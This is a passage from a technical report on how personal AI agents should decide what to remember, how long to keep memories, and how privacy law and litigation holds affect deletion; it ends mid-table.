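When the user stated the preference, the written policy was far more accurate, but the agent still saved almost as many unwanted facts. An agent can therefore have nearly perfect instructions and still save most of what they exclude. AdaMem's gain in accuracy over Mem0 is uncertain. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and stated preferences, the gain was 9.0 points on the original five stories but only about 1.5 points on a new set of 20.

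A written policy is still useful because the principal can read and correct it. But anyone evaluating how well a memory is managed should also give the agent facts that the policy excludes and count how many it saves.

### Trained policies

A developer can train a model by rewarding good results instead of telling it what to save. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Memory* with AgeMem, which gives a model six tools to add, update and delete entries in long-term memory, retrieve entries into the prompt, summarise parts of the conversation, and filter out irrelevant messages.

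Each training run has three stages. The model first receives some information in a casual conversation and may save parts of it. The system then clears the conversation, keeps the memory, and distracts the model with unrelated messages. Finally, the model gets a question whose answer depends on the earlier information. It attempts each task several times, and the system compares the reward *r* for each attempt with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the rewards for that task:

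$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The small number *ε* only prevents division by zero. Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. These steps include saving notes before the model knows the question, so a good note gets credit for an answer that comes much later. A useless note in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the note that helped, but this should partly average out over many attempts.

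Yu and colleagues report that AgeMem consistently outperformed other memory systems on five long-task benchmarks. For a personal agent, the hard part is choosing the reward. A spending limit may matter three times a year, and a leaked diagnosis may cause harm years later, so a short training run is unlikely to reflect either. AgeMem penalizes redundant entries, excessive tool use and overlong prompts, but these have little to do with harm to the principal.

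Du warns that a trained policy could learn to delete safety-critical information and might not work on tasks unlike those it was trained on. It is also hard to explain the model's individual memory actions, so a principal who asks why the agent deleted a note may not get a reliable answer.

### Filtering before writing or before reading

All these methods make mistakes, so it matters when the system filters. If it filters before storing memories, it loses whatever it rejects. It can instead store nearly everything and filter each time before the model reads. Li and Li's results favour filtering before reading, because their system chose memories much better once it knew the question.

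But a filter like this has to know which memories are current. To see how quickly errors undo the gain from dropping outdated memories, Vinayaka replaced more and more of the correct labels, such as "current" or "outdated", with wrong ones for 204 of the test's 530 questions about facts that change, such as where an invented person lives.

The table shows the change in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, in percentage points, from the 62.3% it scored when the prompt included every memory without labels. One method dropped the memories labelled outdated. The other kept every memory but showed the labels and put the memories in order.

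| Labels that were correct | Needed current facts dropped | Change from dropping | Change from showing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 89.4% | 5.4% | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83.2% | 9.3% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 73.7% | 16.7% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61.2% | 25.5% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 54.7% | 27.9% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

Showing the model the labels without dropping any facts was no safer, because wrong labels misled it. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5 at an error rate of 20%, dropping facts still raised accuracy by 18.0 points when the only errors were keeping outdated facts, but by 4.7 points when the only errors were removing current ones.

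Real labelling errors can do more harm than random ones. A simple program that sorted the memories by date labelled 81.2% of them correctly, but dropping memories based on its labels did not improve GPT-4o-mini's score. The program treated a repeated statement as a duplicate, so if someone moved from Boston to Austin and back, it would show them as still living in Austin. When a language model settled the ambiguous cases, dropping memories improved scores by 0.9 to 14.2 points, depending on the model.

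Vinayaka also tested the advice to check before dropping anything. At each error rate, Vinayaka used half of the 204 questions to choose between dropping memories and keeping them all, and the other half to test the choice. Choosing this way gave 65.5% accuracy overall, compared with 64.1% for always dropping and 56.9% for always keeping. The evidence outside these synthetic questions is weak. On 100 fresh questions from a published benchmark, dropping memories gained 3 points, which could be chance.

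In these tests, a wrong label kept a memory out of one prompt. If an agent deletes the memory from storage because of that label, it will lack the memory for every later question too. This is a good reason for the agent to leave most judgements about what is current until it reads its memories to answer a question.

However, these tests measured only accuracy, not the risk of storing a fact. Wrongly keeping a sensitive fact may do more harm than wrongly rejecting it, since the principal can usually explain it again. Write control should therefore focus on keeping out facts that could do serious harm if exposed, and the filter before reading can judge whether ordinary facts are current and relevant.

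### When to ask before saving

The principal usually knows best whether a fact is worth keeping, but every question interrupts them. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved something, Dash and colleagues found about one saved fact for every eleven messages. If ChatGPT had asked each time, the 65 users would have faced about 32 questions each. If it had asked only about data the GDPR specially protects, they would have faced about two each. Two questions are worth the interruption because they give the principal control over the entries that could do the most harm.

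The agent should ask the principal if a mistake would matter and it can't settle the point itself. This applies to sensitive facts, guesses that would change what the agent does, instructions in a pasted document to remember something, and instructions that could be temporary or permanent. For example, "any more" on 3 November could mean permanently or only until the principal's back improves, so the agent can ask whether to keep early mornings free from now on or just for a few weeks.

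When the agent saves a date format, it only needs to mention this briefly in its reply. If the principal sets a spending limit, the agent should save it immediately and repeat it back, because if it waited for an answer before saving, it might make a payment in the meantime.

If the principal ignores the message, an agent that saves a fact and then shows a notice will keep the fact, while one that asks first won't save it. Asking first is therefore safer for a diagnosis. Anthropic combines the two methods by requiring users to opt in to sensitive topics once and then showing them a notice for each entry. The agent can usually wait to ask until the task is done. Someone writing to an insurer about an illness, for example, wants the letter before a discussion of what the agent should remember.

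### What each entry should record

Each entry should name its source, partly because a claim in a user's profile can outlast the conversation it came from, as *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. It should also record when the principal said something and whether the principal stated the claim or the agent inferred it. An agent that had marked "User likes Nirvana" as inferred could check with the principal before buying concert tickets.

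A sensitivity level helps the software decide who may receive the fact, and the series determines which retention rule applies. A review date sets when the agent should check that the entry is still right. Entries should also name the person they concern. In one of AdaMem's tests, 35.2% of the top five memories the search returned were about someone other than the person in the question.

Suppose the principal answers that the agent should avoid early bookings for now and ask again in February. The complete entry could look like this:

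| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | Book nothing before 10:00 |
| About | The principal |
| Source | The principal, chat of 3 November 2026, fourth message |
| Date | Said and confirmed on 3 November 2026 |
| Stated or inferred | Stated |
| Sensitivity | Low |
| Series | Scheduling instructions |
| Review date | 1 February 2027 |
| If the principal doesn't answer at review | Keep the instruction |
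| Replaces | "Prefers meetings at 9:00", saved on 12 March 2026 |

The source field points to the message instead of copying it, because the message also mentions the principal's back, which would make the entry more sensitive. The software should fill in the source and date, since it has the exact values and a model might get them wrong. The model has to supply the text and judge whether the principal stated it, how sensitive it is, and which series it belongs to.

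According to *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), users who can look into an agent's memory see its contents at one moment, but not what the system discarded. A short log of what the agent chose not to save would show a principal whether the write control is too strict, but it shouldn't repeat the rejected facts. The log for 3 November would only need to record that the agent declined to save one remark about health.

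## Setting how long each kind of memory lasts

Besides giving each entry a source, a series and a review date, the agent needs a rule for when to discard it. The federal method for building a retention schedule suits an agent's memory with a few changes.

### From inventory to schedule

The first step is an inventory. The National Archives asks for a description of each series or system rather than a list of every document. The description covers what the series or system contains, who uses it, and which laws or audits affect how long the office needs it. The National Archives advises asking staff about their work instead of their records, because people may not realise that the information they use counts as a record. An agent's designer can likewise start from a task the agent does and list everything it writes while doing it.

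Suppose the agent books a weekend in Lisbon. By the time the principal is home, the agent may have stored the hotel's door code, permission to spend up to €600 on the trip, a payment log and a receipt. It may also have noted that the principal likes quiet rooms and needed a ground-floor room after a knee operation, and guessed that they like Portugal. Only the door code and the spending permission clearly expire when the trip ends.

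The next step is to sort all this into series. A federal schedule can give each series its own line or cover several with one line, known as a big bucket. The series in a bucket must come from the same activity as well as end in the same way, so "everything we delete after a year" would not qualify. Big buckets mean fewer rules, but the National Archives warns that staff often need extra training to tell what belongs in each.

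A model usually has to choose the category for each item in an agent's memory, and every additional category is another chance to choose wrongly. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, describe a memory system that sorts personal facts into 11 categories, each with its own rules for fading, replacement and expiry. When they varied the number of categories, the benefit levelled off at about seven distinct sets of rules.

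Each series then gets a cutoff, a period and a disposition. The period may be a band, such as "no less than 3 years old and no more than 6". A provider could set a band and let the principal choose within it. The choice has to apply to the whole series, because software needs a single period to calculate a date. The National Archives also rules out bands with no upper limit for records that contain private personal information, as most of an agent's records do.

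A schedule needs regular review after it is finished. Every five years, federal agencies must review schedules that are at least ten years old. They must also check that staff are putting records in the right series. An agent can gain access to a bank account overnight, so its schedule needs a review whenever it gets a new tool. A new federal schedule normally covers existing records too. If an agent's provider shortened a period and applied the change to existing entries, thousands of them could be deleted that night. The National Archives gives the public 45 days to comment before it approves a shorter period, and a principal should also get a warning before such a change takes effect.

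### Cutoffs that software can detect

An age-based cutoff needs only the date the agent saved the entry. It suits memories that have no specific moment when they stop being useful, such as the guess about Portugal. The door code is better suited to an event-based cutoff, in this case checkout. The software can find the checkout date in the booking, just as a federal system can look up when a case was closed.

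An entry set to expire after an event will never expire if the software receives no notice of that event. The National Archives advises against scheduling records for destruction when an office or programme ends, since this can keep them much longer than needed. The rule "Delete when the principal closes the account" has the same flaw. An event-based rule for an agent should therefore include a latest date for deletion, such as "at checkout or one year after booking, whichever comes first".

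The software also needs to store cutoffs as real dates, because a cutoff stored as "next month" would never arrive. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, compared a plain search over past chats with their system, which turns each message into short facts and works out the dates as it saves them. Their system answered 71.7% of questions about time correctly, and the plain search 46.1%. For a question about when one speaker planned to go camping, the plain search returned "next month".

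When agents save a fact, they tend to drop wording that suggests it is temporary. Someone who says "I am working at Corvida" may mean a temporary job, but a note that "the user works at Corvida" sounds permanent. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 381 matched pairs of statements that differed in this way to save. In 210 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" while leaving the plain statement as it was, and the opposite never happened. The memory package mem0 dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes.

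The wording affected what some models did later. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user 64% of the time when the note said "works", but only 40% when it said "is working". Other models showed a smaller gap, no gap, or the opposite pattern. When the notes included the user's own words, GLM-5.2 again treated the two kinds of note differently. Quoting the clause about the job would preserve the hint without copying the rest of the message.

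Models may ignore even a clear end date. In one test by Panthi and colleagues, models used at least 59 of 60 facts whose stated end month had passed. In another, the prompt showed the date of the note and today's date and allowed the answer "unknown", and the models almost always gave that answer for expired facts. The software should therefore remove or block expired entries itself. It should also leave out an empty end-date field, because models became more confident that a possibly temporary fact still held when the note included "valid until: not set".

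### "Destroy when no longer needed"

The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) allows agencies to destroy transitory records when they no longer need them for business, or to set a period or rule in advance. Transitory records are routine records that an office requires only briefly, generally for less than 180 days, and doesn't need for legal or financial obligations or as evidence of a decision. The first option uses almost exactly the phrase "destroy when no longer needed", despite the warning that this instruction often leads to over-retention or premature destruction.

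The warning and the exception are compatible, because the guide accepts the phrase where destroying a record immediately would carry little or no risk. Losing a routine meeting reminder a week early, for example, does an office little harm. But this test covers only the risk of deleting too soon. Keeping an agent's notes on a trip can also do harm, since they may show when the principal's home is empty. The guide bars the phrase for records with private personal information, so an agent should use the other option and set a period in advance, such as 30 days after the task ends.

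The same schedule has a useful rule for intermediary records, which exist only to produce another record. An agency destroys them once it has created or updated the final version, or when it no longer needs them for business, whichever is later. For an agent, these would include the notes it makes while drafting a letter, which it can delete once the principal has approved and sent the letter.

### When a stored fact stops paying

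Many facts have no clear end date. A job title might stay right for ten years or change next week without the agent learning of it. The same benefits and drawbacks that determine whether to store such a fact can also determine how long to keep it, except that the chance of an error now grows as the fact ages.

Suppose the agent uses a fact *λ* times a year. Each use gains *b* if the fact is still true and costs *c* if it isn't. Storing it has a yearly exposure cost of *h*, whether or not the agent uses it. Facts of this kind change at a rate of *μ* a year, so the chance that one is still true *t* years after the principal confirmed it is $e^{-\mu t}$. The yearly value of keeping the fact at that age is

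$$\lambda\left[b e^{-\mu t} - c\,(1-e^{-\mu t})\right] - h$$

This equals $\lambda(b+c)e^{-\mu t} - (\lambda c + h)$, which starts at $\lambda b - h$ and falls as the fact ages. It reaches zero at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{\lambda(b+c)}{\lambda c + h}$$

After *t\**, the agent does better without the fact unless someone confirms it. If *h* is at least *λb*, there is no positive holding time, so the agent should never store the fact.

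Suppose a job title changes once every four years on average (*μ* = 0.25) and the agent uses it 50 times a year. A correct use gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 3. The units are arbitrary and don't match the euro amounts in the earlier examples.

| Yearly exposure cost *h* | Holding time *t\** | Chance the title is still right at *t\** |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 14 months | 75% |
| 10 | About 11 months | 80% |
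| 40 | About 2.5 months | 95% |
| 50 or more | Never stored | – |

Even with no penalty for exposure, the agent should stop relying on the title after about 14 months, although the average job in this example lasts four years. One mistake cancels out three correct uses, so using the title is worthwhile only while it is more than 75% likely to be right. Using it more often can't extend the period beyond 14 months, but reducing the penalty for mistakes can. If the penalty for a wrong use were 1 unit instead of 3, the holding time at *h* = 10 would rise from 11 months to about two years.

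The formula depends on several assumptions:

- A change is equally likely at any time, which is wrong for a contract with a fixed end. The stated end date makes a better cutoff there.
- The agent hears nothing in the meantime. If the principal mentions a new job, the agent should replace the title at once.
- The agent never checks the fact before using it, and every mistake costs the same. In reality, the cost depends on where the agent uses the title.
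- The use rate and exposure cost stay constant, and deletion ends the exposure, which is true only if no copies remain.

The rate of change is probably the hardest number to supply. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) points out that the same type of information can last for one user and be transient for another. A contractor who changes clients every six months has a *μ* of 2, which reduces the 11 months to about six weeks. A provider could estimate a starting rate for each series from how often principals correct its entries, then adjust that rate for each person.

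A rough estimate of the fading rate may be good enough for choosing what the agent reads. For ten of their 11 categories, Mullick and Tüzün could divide or multiply the rate by four with little effect on which facts their system retrieved. Errors matter more for the risk of theft, because keeping an entry four times as long gives a thief four times as long to find it.

### A sample schedule

The schedule below applies this reasoning to a personal agent and shows where the eight memories from the storage examples fit. The periods are suggestions for an ordinary principal, not optimal values found by measurement. Legal holds and legal duties to keep or delete something override them.

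| Series and example | Cutoff | Period | Review step | Disposition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions: never pay over €200 without asking | Principal withdraws or replaces the instruction | None after cutoff | List them once a year; keep them if there is no answer | Delete; the log keeps the change | A lost limit can cost money |
| Permissions: pay the rent | Date granted | 12 months, or the end of the task if sooner | Ask two weeks before expiry; end them if there is no answer | Delete; the log keeps the grant | A forgotten permission still lets the agent act |
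| Stable preferences: **coffee order** | Last confirmed | 2 years | Mention at the first use after a year | Delete | Mistakes and exposure both cost little |
| Current circumstances: **job title**, **home address** | Last confirmed, or the day of the change | 6 months; none after a change | Confirm at the first use after 3 months, and before any official form | Replace or delete | They change without notice |
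| Task notes: travel plans | End of the task | 30 days | None | Delete | They are transitory |
| Action logs and receipts: **tax receipt** | Payment settled; for receipts, end of the tax year | 2 years for logs; as long as tax rules require for receipts | Offer an export before deletion | Delete | They are evidence of what the agent did |
| Health and other sensitive facts: **diagnosis in a letter** | Letter sent | None, or 3 months if the principal agrees to save it | Ask at 3 months; delete if there is no answer | Delete | Exposure is costly and uses are few |
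| Facts about others: **friend's pregnancy** | Last contact through the agent, or the event | 1 year; none after an event | Check that the person would expect the note | Delete; never save a confidence unasked | The person usually can't see the entry |
| Inferences: fond of Portugal | Date of the guess | 30 days | Ask before acting on it | Delete, or move to another series if confirmed | Guesses are often wrong |
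| Credentials: **hotel door code** | Checkout | None | None | Delete the same day | The code has no further use |

The eighth example, the **€200 limit**, is in the first row. Instructions and permissions have separate rows because an unanswered question should have opposite effects on them. If the principal ignores the yearly list, the €200 limit stays, but if they ignore a question about the rent, the agent stops paying it. The agent should repeat the rent question before the due date, since missing a rent payment is also a serious mistake.

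An entry often fits two series, and splitting it usually helps. If the principal has had a knee operation and needs a ground-floor room, the operation is a health fact and the need for the room is a current circumstance. Hotels only need to know about the room, so the agent can save "needs a ground-floor room until March" and leave out the operation. A nut allergy is more useful saved as the instruction "never order food containing nuts", which doesn't lapse after three months. The agent should get the principal's agreement before saving it, because it still reveals something about their health.

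If the agent saves a note about the friend's pregnancy after the friend has announced it, the agent deletes the note once the baby is born. If it never hears about the birth, it deletes the note a year after the last contact.

Some principals will need different periods and should be able to set them, but the agent itself should never be able to shorten the periods for the log and the standing instructions.

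### Deleting, asking again, archiving or letting memories fade

Deletion is the only option that both stops an entry from influencing the agent and removes the risk of exposing it, but the agent can't undo it. In Vinayaka's experiments, dropping a current fact by mistake did more harm than keeping an outdated one. Deletion therefore suits entries with a clear end, such as the door code, and entries that would do serious harm if the wrong person saw them.

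Asking the principal works better for useful facts that change without notice. It has a cost too, and the assumptions behind the holding time also give a sensible interval. If each question costs the principal *k* and the agent asks every *T* years, the questions cost *k/T* a year. The fact is out of date for roughly *μT/2* of the time, and each wrong use loses both the benefit and the penalty, *b + c*. The total cost is lowest at about

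$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\mu\lambda(b+c)}}$$

With the job title's numbers and a cost of 1 unit per question, the agent should ask every 2.4 months. Over the 11-month holding time, storing the title is worth about 17 units without asking and about 27 with asking. The exposure cost doesn't appear in the equation because asking doesn't reduce it, so asking more often won't help if the title is too risky to store.

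An archive that only the principal can open suits old conversations and facts such as a former address, but the agent must have no access to it. In the system built by Edogun and colleagues, faded facts move to an archive that the software still searches on every query. That may help recall, but an old fact can still influence answers and appear in letters. An archive also needs its own retention period, or its contents will never expire.

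Many researchers prefer gradual decay, modelled on human forgetting. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist, found that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. *FadeMem* (2026) gives each memory a strength that falls over *d* days:

$$s(d) = s(0)\,e^{-r d^{\beta}}$$

Important memories have a smaller *r* and so fade more slowly. The exponent *β* is 0.8 for long-term memories and 1.2 for short-term ones. A memory's strength rises again each time the system accesses it. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes systems that forget entries by age, by how rarely they retrieve them, and by judged importance, though some systems combine these criteria. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that counts time from the last successful retrieval and removes or archives an entry when its relevance falls below a threshold.

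Making all memories fade at the same speed works badly. *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) compares its approach to that of western scrub jays, which store both worms and peanuts. The jays go back for the worms while they are fresh and for the peanuts once the worms have rotted. The paper's system similarly makes each memory fade at a rate based on its type. On a test of how well systems handle unfamiliar time intervals, removing these rates reduced the system's advantage by a factor of 5.7. But its gains shrank with stronger models, and it did worse than other systems on tasks that involved consolidating facts.

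Mullick and Tüzün also found that their system made things up less often when it used categories. When they replaced their 11 categories with general rules for fading, replacement and expiry, the share of questions on which it made things up rose from 12.0% to 24.2% of all questions, while the share of correct answers didn't change significantly. Their half-lives, the times in which a fact loses half its weight, run from 4 days for logistics to 19 days for identity. These numbers affect ranking, and a provider that used them as retention periods would delete a principal's name within months.

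The main weakness of decay is that in many systems each retrieval restores a memory's strength, so an error survives because the agent keeps repeating it. The term $e^{-\mu t}$ in the holding-time formula, though shaped like a forgetting curve, represents the chance that a fact is still true. Retrieving a job title fifty times doesn't raise that chance. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that keeping entries by recency or frequency of access may preserve ones that an attacker planted and discard legitimate ones.

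Decay also removes facts that matter only rarely. In Edogun and colleagues' system, an ordinary fact leaves working memory after 46 turns of conversation if the system never retrieves it, or after 206 turns if the system has retrieved it ten times. A talkative user could reach 46 turns in a day. Core facts about the user never fade, which the researchers call "a policy decision rather than a measurement". When they used the decay weights to rank search results, the system found the answer 5.3 percentage points less often. They concluded that the decay curve is useful for controlling what stays in storage, but not for ranking what the system retrieves.

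Some products combine expiry with renewal. GitHub's Copilot Memory, which stores coding conventions and programmers' preferences, deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, but the timer may restart when Copilot validates and uses the entry. Copilot validates facts about a project by checking the code that the entry cites, which is a good reason to restart the timer, but it can use only its best judgement to validate personal preferences.

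A 28-day limit is reasonable for code but too short for instructions that a personal agent rarely uses. If the €200 limit matters three times a year at random moments, it has about a 79% chance of going unused in any given 28 days. *NeuSymMS* (2026) avoids this problem by saving preferences and instructions straight to long-term memory. It deactivates short-term facts after 24 hours if they haven't been used, and moves them to long-term memory after three uses. But it also saves personal facts straight to long-term memory because they are durable, without considering how sensitive they are.

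Some commercial tools let developers set expiry dates for memories, but the defaults may not include them. In Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank*, the sample default configuration sets an expiry period of 365 days for old versions of memories and none for the memories themselves. Google Cloud's *Configuration for TTL of the memories in the Memory Bank* describes separate periods for new and updated entries. An update starts a new period, even if the new information doesn't confirm the old. If the agent adds a doorbell instruction to an entry with the principal's address, the address also gets a new period, although nobody has checked it. A "last confirmed" date, separate from the date of the last edit, prevents this.

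Expiry dates therefore suit a personal agent better than decay. The principal can read a date in advance and object to it, and an auditor can check whether the software followed it. A decaying score could still help to choose which preferences to ask about first.

### Life events as cutoffs

Some events end facts in several series at once. When a principal changes jobs, the title, work email address, commute and manager's name all go out of date, and a permission to accept meetings might too. If related entries share a label, such as the employer's name, the agent can show them to the principal in one list instead of discovering each outdated fact by making a mistake.

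The entries on the list end on different days. The title changes when the new job starts, access to the old calendar should end on the last day of the old job, and an unpaid expense claim stays open until the money arrives. The agent also has to distinguish plans from events. In an example from Mullick and Tüzün, a person in Istanbul who is "thinking about moving to London" keeps Istanbul as their recorded city until they have "moved to London." Likewise, the agent shouldn't delete a user's current employer because of a job offer.

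A separation is harder to detect and easier to get wrong. The agent shouldn't treat a complaint about an argument as a separation, or raise the possibility of one on its own. But if the principal writes that they and Alex have split up, an earlier instruction to send Alex the principal's travel plans could become dangerous within the hour. The agent should suspend everything that shares information with Alex or lets Alex approve payments, and then ask what to end. It should wait before deleting anything, because couples reconcile and a lawyer may need the records. Once the principal confirms, it can delete facts about Alex that served only the shared household, such as clothes sizes and favourite restaurants.

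A child's coming of age is the easiest of these events to schedule, since the date follows from the date of birth. By then, a parent's agent may have collected eighteen years of vaccination records, school reports and medical appointments. The parent has less reason to keep these once they are no longer responsible for the child. A few months before the birthday, the agent could suggest that the parent and child go through the records together. The parent's agent could then transfer the vaccination dates to the young adult's own agent and delete its copy. It can keep the birthday, but it should lose its permission to make appointments in the child's name.

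The review step fails when the principal dies, because nobody is left to answer. A rule of "keep if there is no answer" would preserve the instructions forever, and an agent that still had permission to act might go on renewing subscriptions and sending birthday greetings. Silence alone is poor evidence of death, since the principal could be in hospital or on a long walk without a phone, but it is enough to justify a pause. After several unanswered reviews, the agent could stop taking new actions and contact someone the principal had named in advance.

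The principal should also decide in advance what happens to each kind of memory when they die. The action log and receipts may help whoever settles the estate. Old conversations could go to a partner or child if the principal wants that. By default, the agent should delete health facts, inferences and other people's confidences, because the principal may never have meant the family to read them.

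## Legal duties to delete, to keep and to suspend deletion

A retention schedule reflects what the provider and the principal want, but the law can override it. Privacy law may require a provider to delete a memory before its scheduled date. Record-keeping rules may require an employer to keep one for years, and the prospect of a lawsuit can stop deletion. These duties depend largely on where people live. The GDPR applies across the European Union and, in nearly the same form, in the United Kingdom. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but several states have passed privacy laws, including the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

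### Limits on keeping and rights to erase

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may keep data that identify someone only for as long as it needs them for the purpose they were collected for. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the provider has to choose one, or at least criteria for one, and tell people what it is. A provider would struggle to justify keeping a hotel door code for two years after checkout, because the code was needed only for that stay.

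A provider could try to get round the limit by defining its purpose as "personalising your experience", which would justify keeping nearly anything. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations may be tempted to set purposes too broadly, and that they should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. The text is part of a January 2026 report of the ICO's early thinking, which is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out.

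People's rights under the two laws overlap a good deal:

| | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the data | A copy, plus the planned retention period | The information the business has collected about the person, including inferences |
| Correcting errors | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting | If the purpose has ended, the person withdraws consent, or another listed ground applies | Information the business collected from the person |
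| Main exceptions to deletion | Legal obligations, legal claims, free expression, public health, research and archiving | Providing a requested service, security, debugging, legal obligations and claims, internal uses the person would expect |
| Time to answer | One month, or three for complex requests | 45 days, or 90 with notice |

Suppose a principal closes an account and asks the provider to erase everything, including a coffee order and a log of two payments to the same plumber. The provider has no further purpose for the coffee order and must erase it. Under the GDPR, it may keep the payment entries if it needs them to defend itself against a claim that its agent paid twice. This exception covers only the data needed for that defence.

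Legal rights are harder to apply to the agent's guesses about a user. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) gives the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a system that wrongly infers the user is no longer allergic. Under the GDPR, this inference is inaccurate personal data, and the user can have it corrected. The CCPA also treats inferences as personal information if a business uses them to profile someone. But its right to delete covers only information the business collected *from* the person, and a guess may not count. A Californian can see and correct the guess, but may have to rely on the product's own delete button to delete it.

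The same wording matters even more for people who never used the agent. In Europe, the friend whose pregnancy the agent noted has rights over that note, because the rights belong to the person the data describe. California's right to delete would probably not help her, since the information came from the principal. In both places, she would first have to know that the note exists. The provider would then have to find it among the principal's stored memories and answer her without revealing the principal's chats.

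Spain's regulator has gone into the most detail about agents' memory. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats an agent's logs as a second memory alongside the one it works from, and says designers should build access, correction and erasure into the system from the start. It recommends strict retention periods for each component and category of data, and automatic clean-ups that expire unused entries and delete credentials the agent no longer needs. Users should be able to switch off persistent memory where appropriate, and a prompt telling the model to ignore what it has stored doesn't count as switching it off.

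Logs make erasure awkward because they help auditors trace an agent's actions but can also amount to surveillance of its users. The AEPD suggests that components serving many tasks, such as the language model, should log only where a request came from and what type it was, while a separate log for each task holds the content. A personal agent could do the same. Its action log would record the payment to the plumber, and the model's log would not need a second copy.

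### Who has to comply

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The provider of a consumer agent is normally the controller of the memory it holds, so the principal sends requests to the provider.

At work, the controller is usually the employer. The AEPD compares a hired agent service to a travel agency that books trips for a company's staff, where the company remains the controller and the agency is its processor. An employee who wants to see what the agent has stored should therefore ask the employer. If the provider also uses the employees' chats to train its own models, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis for it.

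If the memory is instead stored in a folder on the principal's own computer, as with OpenClaw, a friend mentioned in a note can't use the GDPR or the CCPA to make the principal delete it. The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, and the CCPA applies only to businesses.

The household exemption is narrow, though. In 2003, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover a Swedish woman who had put details about fellow church volunteers on a public website. In 2014, it ruled the same way on a home security camera that filmed the street. By analogy, an agent that posts about the neighbours, or keeps a freelancer's client list, probably falls under the GDPR even if all its files stay on a laptop. The exemption also protects only the individual, so if a local agent sends its notes to a company's model, that company has duties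 for the text it receives.

Regulators have given little guidance to people who run their own agents for personal use. The AEPD excludes domestic use from its document but notes that such use may also raise compliance issues. The ICO expects most people to get their agents from a company and doubts that ordinary users could run the necessary safeguards alone.

Privacy law and the rules on preserving evidence assign responsibility differently. In a US federal civil case, each side has to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". That covers a folder on a laptop and usually an online account whose contents the person can download. A principal who has no duties to the friend under privacy law may still have to show a court what the folder says about her.

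### When deletion has to stop

The duty to preserve evidence begins before anyone files a lawsuit. Many US courts hold that it starts when litigation is reasonably foreseeable, according to the drafting committee's notes in the e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*. A letter threatening to sue would normally be enough, as would a person's own decision to sue, but a vague worry would not. The committee tells judges to consider how much the person knew at the time about the likely lawsuit and the relevance of the information, and to avoid judging with hindsight. In England, lawyers must tell clients to preserve documents as soon as the clients contemplate litigation.

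The hold covers only the information in memory that is relevant to the dispute, whether it helps or hurts the person who has it. The committee asks for reasonable steps rather than perfection, in proportion to the person's resources and what is at stake.

Even with deletion switched off, an agent can destroy old wording when it merges duplicates or rewrites a profile summary after each chat. The committee noted in 2006 that computer systems routinely alter and overwrite information, often without the operator knowing. The safest step is to take a dated copy of everything relevant on the first day of the hold, including each entry's source and history.

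A hold ends when the case and any appeal are over, the parties settle, or the time limit for suing runs out, unless another foreseeable case requires the same records. Software can rarely tell when this has happened, so a person has to release the hold. The next scheduled deletion run should then remove any entries that expired during the hold. A review every six months or so would catch forgotten holds, which keep records longer than necessary.

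### The price of losing evidence

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the sanctions for losing electronic records. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the duty to preserve those records comes from earlier court decisions, not from the rule. A judge can act under the rule only if the person should have preserved the records, lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace them from another source.

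If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing records. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the person who lost the information intended to keep it from the opponent. The judge may then presume that the lost record was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against that person.

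Before the current rule took effect in December 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a jury could assume that evidence lost through carelessness would have hurt the party that lost it. Several had decided it could, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. The committee that drafted the rule rejected this view because a careless person is as likely to lose helpful evidence as harmful evidence. The change applies only to electronic records, so carelessly throwing away a signed paper contract can still have harsher consequences than carelessly deleting an electronic one.

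Suppose a principal in Ohio hires an Indiana company to replace a roof. The principal's agent keeps notes on the job, which ends on 2 March, and will delete them on 1 April under a 30-day rule for task notes. On 10 March the roof leaks a little, and the company promises to come back. On 20 March a ceiling collapses, causing $90,000 of damage. The company denies responsibility, and the principal tells the agent, "Find me a lawyer, I'm going to sue." Because the parties are from different states and so much money is at stake, the case could go to federal court.

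One of the agent's notes records that the principal insisted on a cheaper underlay against the company's advice. The small leak probably didn't make a lawsuit foreseeable, but the events of 20 March did. The consequences of losing the note depend on when and why it disappeared.

| What happened to the note | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted it on 5 March, under a shorter period the principal had set | None, because the duty had not begun |
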